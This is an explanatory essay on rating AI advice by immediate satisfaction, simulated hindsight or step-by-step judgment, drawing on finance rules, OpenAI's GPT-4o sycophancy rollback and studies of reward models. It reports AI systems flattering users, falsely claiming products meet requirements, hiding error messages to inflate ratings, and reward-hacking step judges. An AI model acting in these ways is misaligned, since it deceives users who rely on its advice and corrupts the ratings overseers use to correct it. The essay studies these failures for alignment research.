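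Regulators of people who sell investments also look at the basis for a recommendation. The suitability rule of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for thinking that an investment suits at least some investors and the particular customer, and that a series of trades isn't excessive. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest at the time they make a recommendation.

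Regulators have mostly applied these duties to AI unchanged. In 2024 FINRA told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and the European Union's markets regulator said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in software that steers investors, but withdrew it in 2025.

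Some firms leave the final decision to the customer. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts, and Hong reports that customers must approve each trade before it goes through. This makes the customer the overseer, although someone who asks an AI for stock picks may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one.

Judging conduct has a serious weakness, because a reasonable explanation may have nothing to do with whether the advice works. In Wang's main runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions, and someone reviewing the process might well have accepted that. But the news added nothing measurable to the returns, since the agents' trades did no worse when Wang paired each company with another company's headlines.

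An adviser can also be careful and honest and still earn clients slightly less than the market for an entire career. If a client's money would earn 7 percent a year in an index fund but earns 5 percent with the adviser, the client ends up with 43 percent less after 30 years. A rule against judging advice in hindsight protects good advisers from being blamed for bad luck, but it makes this kind of failure hard to penalise.

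Reviewing one recommendation at a time also misses the risk that a model will lead many people to hold the same shares. A broker's poor advice harms that broker's own clients, but a million customers might ask the same AI. Each recommendation may suit the person who gets it, yet all of them could lose money on the same day.

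## Chatbot advice rated on the spot or after the outcome

Share prices eventually show whether an investment adviser's clients made money. But when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or confront a friend, its developer often learns only whether the person liked the answer. In April 2025, this kind of feedback misled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

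OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the changes, so nobody outside it knows how much the user ratings contributed to the problem.

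OpenAI missed the problem in its reviews before release. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

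In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Short-term feedback explains part of the failure, because a user who presses thumbs-up is making a foresight evaluation, before she has quit a job or confronted a friend. But OpenAI recognised the fault within three days of starting the release, far too soon to learn how anyone's career had turned out, and its testers had sensed something even earlier. People who were looking for the flattery could spot it immediately, but OpenAI had given too much weight to feedback from the users being flattered.

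Other chatbots have the same tendency. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. People who got sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would return to the chatbot, so a developer who judged the advice by the number of returning users would have considered it successful.

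### Ratings that depend on the rater's beliefs

A year before the update, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzed what happens when raters see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log afterwards, but the agent can hide error messages.

Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a visible failure and 0 if the agent didn't try. When the log shows no result, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it didn't try, so she gives −0.1. An agent that hides its errors therefore averages 0.45 points, compared with 0 for an agent that shows them, although both fail equally often.

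Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A rater who always assumed that a silent log meant failure would remove the incentive to hide errors. But if she is so suspicious that she takes a silent log to mean the agent did nothing, the agent may fill the log with details she would rather not read, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

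They proved that when ratings lead to the wrong policy, at least one of these faults must be present, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. Let J be a policy's average true return and J′ the average return that raters believe they are seeing. The gap between the two is

J′ − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the return and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Compared with the policy that is really best, the policy that looks best has a higher J′ and a lower J, so its gap is larger. Either E⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification.

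If the developer knows exactly how raters form their beliefs, training can account for those beliefs. This correction found the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary training had failed. It can't always work, because raters may give the same rating to a good outcome and a bad one that look the same to them.

In this theory the rater misjudges something that has already happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, extended the idea to advice, where the rater has to judge something that hasn't happened yet. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

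Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has a certain feature, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U is how well things can be expected to go for the user if the world is in state s and she acts on z. In the first line, b is the probability she gives to each state. In the second, P is the probability given by a separate model of the world that isn't given the conversation.

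The chatbot's words change z. In the foresight value, z affects both what the user does and what she expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise the value just by making her optimistic. In the hindsight value, z affects only what she does, so the chatbot can raise the value only by leading her to a decision with a better expected outcome under the model.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K and she is 90 percent sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it tells the truth, she buys nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore rates 0.8 points higher than the truth on the spot, but 1 point lower once she has unpacked the television and found that it lacks 8K.

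### The shopping experiment

In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, an AI model simulates what the user would do with the advice and how that would turn out. The rater sees this simulated outcome and then rates the advice, without waiting for the real outcome.

The method was tested in an imaginary shop with ten kinds of product, including televisions and laptops. Each customer had one essential requirement and had to choose among three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot could see a table listing eight features of each product, some marked as not specified, so the customer had to ask about them.

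The researchers scored each decision by its utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

In one scenario the customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. Two sets could do this, one for $1,475 and one for $1,807. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,475 / 1,807, or about 0.82.

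The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the simulator and the rater. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, chose what to buy from each and rated which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. In one version the rater judged straight after the conversation, and in another, called partial hindsight, it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

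With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since no decision can score below −1, customers must have bought an unsuitable product at least 71 percent of the time. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. These figures come from a training method that keeps producing new answers and scoring them. A method that learned only from the fixed set of comparisons had a utility of −0.51 with immediate ratings and the same 0.18 with partial hindsight.

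The pattern was similar when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping also affected how truthful the models were on other topics. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a group of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how the chatbots misled customers. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8 percent of cases where the table showed that it didn't, and in 20.9 percent where the table didn't say. After training on immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 percent. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, which changed much less than its claims. Training therefore seems to have made the model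 less likely to report its beliefs, rather than making those beliefs less accurate.

Partial hindsight did not penalize misleading advice when the outcome failed to reveal a better option. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, so the customer bought it and paid $180 too much. The racks were adjustable, as promised, and the simulated outcome did not reveal the cheaper model. A simulation can show what would have happened with a different choice more easily than real life can, and Liang and colleagues also tried a version that told the rater about all the products.

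### Human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with the two versions of Llama-3-8B, 100 with each. The study used ten scenarios. Participants chose which questions to ask, read the chatbot's pre-generated answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

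| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64 percent | 23 percent |

Before learning the outcome, people were about equally happy with the two chatbots. A trial that relied on users' first reactions, as OpenAI's did, could not have shown which chatbot was harmful and which was useful.

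The experiment tested hindsight under favourable conditions, though. Half of the participants finished within five minutes, and the outcome they saw was a message about whether a product had a certain feature. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the television. The message also settled the question completely, which no single outcome does for advice about surgery or marriage.

The researchers also checked whether their simulated customer behaved like a person. In all ten scenarios tested, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants, and its purchases matched theirs 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

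### How wrong the simulator can be

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help, because the chatbot cannot bias its predictions toward better outcomes. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same small model they were training. Utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the large simulator and −0.71 using immediate ratings.

The argument works well for random mistakes. If the simulator is wrong one time in five, an unsuitable product scores −0.6 on average and the cheapest suitable one scores 0.6. Buying nothing still scores 0, so the order stays the same. The simulator would have to be wrong more than half the time to reverse the order.

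Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain supplement will cure insomnia, the chatbot can't change that prediction, but training will reward it for getting more people to buy the supplement. The chatbot can therefore earn reward from the simulator's errors by influencing people's decisions.

Even then, the damage is limited if the simulator's estimate for every possible decision is within some amount ε of the truth. The decision it ranks highest can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the simulator can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. Immediate ratings have no such limit, because the size of the user's error depends on how persuasive the chatbot is.

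This protection requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, as Liang and colleagues recommend. The rater is harder to protect because their method has the rater consider both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation, so a charming chatbot might still get too high a rating after a bad purchase.

The simulator may also share the chatbot's factual errors. If both learned from the same outdated medical advice, the simulator will show patients recovering, and hindsight training will reinforce the mistake. Suppose the chatbot and the simulator are each wrong about 10 percent of the facts behind the advice. If their errors are independent, the simulator will miss only one in ten of the chatbot's errors. If 60 percent of their errors coincide, it will miss six in ten. The test with the smaller simulator provides little evidence about this danger, because the right answers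 were set by a table of features that the chatbot could read.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more often between accurate models and between models from the same developer. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models acting as judges, finds that judges from different companies share errors about as much as judges from the same company, so choosing a simulator from another company may not solve the problem.

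Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as simulators become more capable. Better simulators should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Capable models are not always good at imitating users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely complained about the agent's mistakes, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. They also rated the agent too generously. Apart from OpenAI's models, more capable models weren't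 reliably more realistic.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how such errors affect training. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. People preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58 percent of the time. In a separate automated test, making the simulator larger helped only when it had been trained on real messages.

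So an inaccurate simulator may be useless without being harmful. But Suh and colleagues asked people which assistant they preferred, and didn't follow what happened to anyone who took an assistant's advice.

### Harm after the simulation ends

Every simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that if it covers N steps, whatever happens afterwards can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

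γᴺ⁺¹ × (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − γ)

where r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step and γ is the discount factor. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a simulation of 30 days could miss up to 73 percent of the largest possible difference. A simulation of a year could miss only 2.5 percent.

The formula assumes that the simulated days are accurate, but a model that predicts next week fairly well may predict next spring poorly. Extending the simulation therefore replaces the error from stopping early with error from inaccurate predictions. Stopping early teaches the chatbot to favor short-term benefits. For example, a chatbot trained on 30-day simulations would be rewarded for advising someone to avoid a difficult friend if that brought a month of relief, even if years of loneliness followed. Liang and colleagues accept that long processes with many stages will need a more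 elaborate method.

### Asking real users again later

A developer can also ask users to rate advice again once they have acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation about a subject such as travel or shopping. When it detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether the user would change the rating.

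In a two-week study, eight people rated 71 chatbot conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that trust falls in general. Of the five qualities measured, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and that result was barely significant. Most of the conversations were about homework. The extension also can't detect whether a user acted on the advice, since a related email may not have resulted from it.

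A chatbot can influence delayed ratings too. If it persuades a user that a quarrel is entirely her sister's fault, she may still think the advice was wise after the two stop speaking. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would not catch this. In Kenya, patients' satisfaction was also a poor guide to their care. Some researchers also object that rewarding later results encourages reward hacking over many steps.

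A comparison group makes delayed feedback much more informative. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did more than 60 percent when the stakes were high.

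People who had followed the advice rated its emotional effect about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The difference was just as large among people who had talked about hobbies, and the hobby group had about the same well-being at the end as the other group, so the higher ratings alone would not show a developer that the advice worked. Perhaps following any advice helps a little, or perhaps people who are ready to change their lives both follow advice and feel better.

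The trial tested one short conversation, with a filter that blocked harmful replies, so it can't rule out harm from months of use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which different kinds of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on people's outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. A company with only its own usage records would see the second pattern but couldn't tell whether the chatbot was making people unhappy or unhappy people were talking to it more.

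## Mathematical reasoning: rewarding steps or final answers

In the chatbot experiments, it mattered when the rater judged the advice. A developer can also have the rater score each step of the model's reasoning instead of the result. Researchers first compared the two approaches in language models using school mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer immediately and a person can follow every step.

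### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a language model in two main ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In the process version, the model imitated step-by-step solutions written by people. In the outcome version, it saw only five worked solutions. It then wrote 96 attempts at each training problem, learned from the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the procedure.

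The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one mistaken step in the model's solution. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. Its final answer was either the most common answer among them or the answer whose solutions had the highest total quality score from a second model, called the reward model.

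| Training | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Written steps | Majority vote | 22.3 percent | 11.4 percent |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 percent | 12.4 percent |
| Written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8 percent | 4.4 percent |
| Written steps | Process reward model | 14.1 percent | 3.5 percent |

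The two versions got about the same number of answers right, and the outcome-trained version needed far less human writing, but its reasoning was worse. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained version worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the correct answer, 12.

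After each step of a solution, the outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were correct. To train the process model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels.

The outcome reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer was right, yet it agreed with those labels only 77 percent of the time and with the human step labels 85 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to spot a bad step than to work out the answer itself. When they trained the outcome version against this reward model instead of directly against the answers, its trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They warned that this might not happen in other fields, where bad steps can more often lead to good results.

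The comparison has weaknesses. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and got few labels of its own, so their similar performance isn't surprising. The raters also disagreed about what counted as a mistake, even in grade-school arithmetic. The trace error of 19.8 percent is an average, and would be 7.9 percent if a step counted as wrong only when both raters objected, or 31.7 percent if one objection were enough.

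### 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. People labelled 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The reward model learned from the labels up to the first mistake in each solution.

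Labels are expensive, so Lightman and colleagues chose to label the solutions that would improve the reward model most. The solutions they chose had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. In a smaller test, they estimated that each label selected this way was worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones.

The process reward model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 give 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

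The researchers then had their model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let each method pick one. Majority voting was right on 69.6 percent of the problems, the outcome reward model on 72.4 percent and the process reward model on 78.2 percent. The process model's lead over the outcome model widened as the number of solutions grew, reaching 29 problems. A larger set contains more wrong solutions that look right, and the process model was less likely to pick them. It also led on 234 recent exam and competition questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, by 72.9 percent to 63.8 percent.

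This comparison still did not isolate the effect of label type, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions, changing only the type of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when the large model supplied them than when they came from checking the final answer, probably because the large model could reject a solution like the one about the masks.

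*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the conflict with the DeepMind result mainly to the amount of labelling. Training with a few step labels works about as well as training with many outcome labels, and it works better as more step labels are added. Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". Safer training methods often make a model less capable, but process supervision rewarded reasoning that people endorse and also led to more correct answers.

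However, they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, which turned out to matter.

### Labelling steps without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. The usual substitute is to start from a partial solution, let a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer:

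Step score = c / N

Here N is the number of continuations, c is the number that end correctly, and c/N is a simple estimate of the value function. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step of a solution but only one of eight succeeds after the fourth, the error is probably in the fourth step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, with using such estimates to train process reward models on a larger scale.

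The scores are noisy. If half of all possible continuations would succeed, a score based on eight of them will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. The scores can also be wrong in ways that more sampling won't fix. Once a solution says that there are two days in a day and so Tyrion needs 12 masks, which is the correct answer, nearly every continuation will answer 12, and the nonsensical step will get a high score. An excellent first step that the model can't follow up gets a score near zero, because the score also depends on the model's ability to finish the solution.

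*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of this research, reports that automatic labels can be less reliable than judgments by people or language models, though filtering for consensus helps. The review also describes PRIME, a method that skips the separate labelling stage. PRIME derives step rewards from a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right, and keeps updating that model on new solutions during training.

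### Two meanings of process supervision

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for both automatic and human step labels. The two kinds of label can disagree, just as a chess move's results can disagree with a grandmaster's opinion of it. For example, the step about two days in a day scores very well on the automatic measure, but a human would label it wrong.

Scoring a step by its link to the outcome is a form of outcome supervision that divides the credit among individual steps. The AI Clinician scored each dose this way, using records of which patients had survived. To score "try physiotherapy first" the same way, a developer would have to run the patient's next ten years eight times and count how often the patient did well. A simulator could do that, but its mistakes would affect the scores.

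Endorsement needs only an overseer who can read a step and judge it, so unlike rewarding outcomes, it works when no outcome is available. It fails when the overseer accepts a persuasive step that is wrong, or rejects a good one because she can't follow it, as with Christiano's particle accelerator.

The human labels in these experiments relied partly on known answers. Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers the reference solution to each problem, and Lightman and colleagues used the answer key to choose which solutions to label. Someone labelling the steps of a 30-year investment plan would have neither a reference solution nor an answer key.

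### Step rewards that cancel out

Rewarding steps can change what an agent learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, collecting a reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

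Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found how to add step rewards without this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the situation is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves somewhere more promising and pays the gain back when it leaves. A full lap on the bicycle earns nothing extra.

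Suppose a model can choose between two three-step solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. An overseer supplies the potentials, and she mistakenly finds the wrong solution much more promising. The potential at the end is always 0.

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
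| Potential after step 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Potential after step 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Potential after step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra rewards for the three steps | 0.1, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.7, 0, −0.9 |
| Sum of the extra rewards | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The extra rewards come to the same sum for both solutions because the middle potentials cancel:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

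The correct solution is still ahead by exactly 1. If the developer had used the overseer's scores after steps 1 and 2 directly as rewards, the wrong solution would have received 1.8 and the correct one 1.7.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other added reward might, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Good potentials can help an agent learn faster. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function, which is roughly what the automatic step labels estimate.

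The same cancellation makes shaping useless when there is no outcome to reward. Without the reward for the answer, both solutions in the table total −0.2, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An overseer's opinion of the steps can affect what an agent finally learns only if the rewards based on it don't cancel, and then her mistakes can affect it too.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state when maximising step rewards of any form guarantees behaviour that is optimal for the final outcome. It does so if and only if, at every point the agent might reach, every action that leads to the highest possible total of step rewards also leads to the best possible expected outcome.

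This nearly restates the definition of "best", but it clarifies what a developer has to get right. Individual step scores can be far from the truth as long as the right action has the highest total. Wu and colleagues also give a limit on the error in the totals that guarantees this. For example, if the best action has a 60 percent chance of success and the next best has 50 percent, totals that are each off by less than 5 points can't reverse the order.

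Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a small task in which an agent pays for noisy clues and then guesses a hidden answer. Agents trained on the final result behaved most like the optimal planner, while those trained on each clue's immediate usefulness behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. As the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, the learned behaviour moved towards the optimal planner. Violations of the condition disappeared once later progress counted for between 90 and 95 percent as much as immediate progress. But the researchers could count violations only because the task was small enough to compute the best action exactly, and a developer who can't observe outcomes can't do the same check.

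### Ought's case for judging steps

In 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued that developers should supervise an AI system's process rather than its results wherever they can. Its first reason was that many important tasks have no outcomes that developers can use for training. Training on results works well for holding people's attention or predicting the next 30 minutes, but not for predicting the next 30 years, setting policy or doing theoretical research. Ought warned that if AI improves only where feedback is quick, it will become much better at persuading people than at helping them plan.

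The second reason was safety. Outcome measures are imperfect, and a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Uesato and colleagues similarly argued that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, whereas one rewarded for each action separately gains nothing from changing what users will want later.

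Ought breaks a long task into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge separately. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might check whether each study covers people like her, whether it was a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased, then combine the studies that pass. Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and their deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

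The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that a good process usually gets its reputation from earlier outcomes. Engineers trust a telescope's modules partly because they have tested modules, and people trust randomised trials because weaker kinds of study have misled them before. Ought's position is still reasonable, since a planner can apply methods that worked on short problems to a long one. But this gives less support for judging kinds of reasoning that nobody has tested.

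Ought also described how developers could combine the two approaches in a business adviser. An adviser trained on outcomes would learn from the returns on past decisions. One trained on process would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who examines them with AI tools. A combined version would follow the supervisor's judgment but use predicted long-term results to choose among options she finds about equally good.

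Ought expected competition to favour training on outcomes, because a developer who starts with understandable parts can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it. The parts then stop making sense individually. Ought hoped that systems made of understandable parts might reject such changes to themselves. One reader of Ought's post replied that the people maintaining a system would face strong pressure to optimise it for results and had no obvious reason to build in that restraint. Another suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome more carefully.

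### Why reasoning models went back to final answers

In mathematics, rewarding final answers soon won out over rewarding steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to include the model, describes how DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Fixed rules determined the rewards by checking whether the answer was right, or whether code ran correctly, and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

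DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons the company gave. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the judge needs retraining, which complicates the process.

The concern about reward hacking explains why Lightman and colleagues' success did not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their reward model had to pick the best of 1,860 solutions from a model that had not been trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the model writing the solutions to raise those scores, so any habit that the reward model overrates will become more common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training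 progresses.

Ought had expected gaming to be a problem when rewarding outcomes, but DeepSeek found it when supervising steps. Both can be right, because some measures are easier to game than others, even among outcomes. A chatbot can use flattery to inflate a user's satisfaction, but not to make a wrong answer to an algebra problem correct.

A model can learn from a single reward for thousands of words of reasoning. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that beat the average for the same problem, as the forecasting model's training did. If three of eight attempts are right, training makes everything in those three more likely, including any bad steps, and everything in the five failures less likely. Bad steps appear more often in failures, so over enough problems they become less likely. This takes a huge number of attempts, which is practical when a computer can mark each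 one instantly.

Step labels may also have penalised self-correction. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and in Lightman and colleagues' method one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it would do badly under either scheme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek-R1 learned to correct itself because only its answers were rewarded, and that close supervision of each step would have prevented this. That is plausible, but the guide offers no experiment to support it.

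After the reasoning stages, DeepSeek trained R1 on a wider range of tasks. It used learned reward models based on preferences for tasks that a rule can't judge, such as writing a letter of condolence. Its report leaves open how to train on tasks without a reliable reward. Other developers also adopted training on answers that a program can check, which is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

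### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers still work on step rewards but have become more cautious about them. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that they improve credit assignment and make learning more efficient, but warns against making them the main reward, because models learn to exploit the judge's quirks. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that trained step judges usually fail on unfamiliar problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

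One response is to have a program check the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models brought back the weakness that checkable answers had removed, and replaces them with automatic tests of whether each step meets its formal specification. These tests need no labels, and a model can't pass a type check by sounding persuasive. But a step can meet its specification and still be a bad idea. The paper notes that when agents browse or use software, the quality of an action usually has to be estimated from what happens later.

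Other researchers have applied step-by-step judging to subjects with no answer key. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biological protocol. *PRO-Step* judges the steps a model takes when it looks things up for research, and each step must be both logical and supported by the passages the model retrieved.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used step rewards to train models to write long reports. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each paragraph on how well it followed the outline, fit with the text before it and addressed the question. This raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and worked better than training with one score for the whole document, probably because a good paragraph no longer lost credit for a bad one elsewhere.

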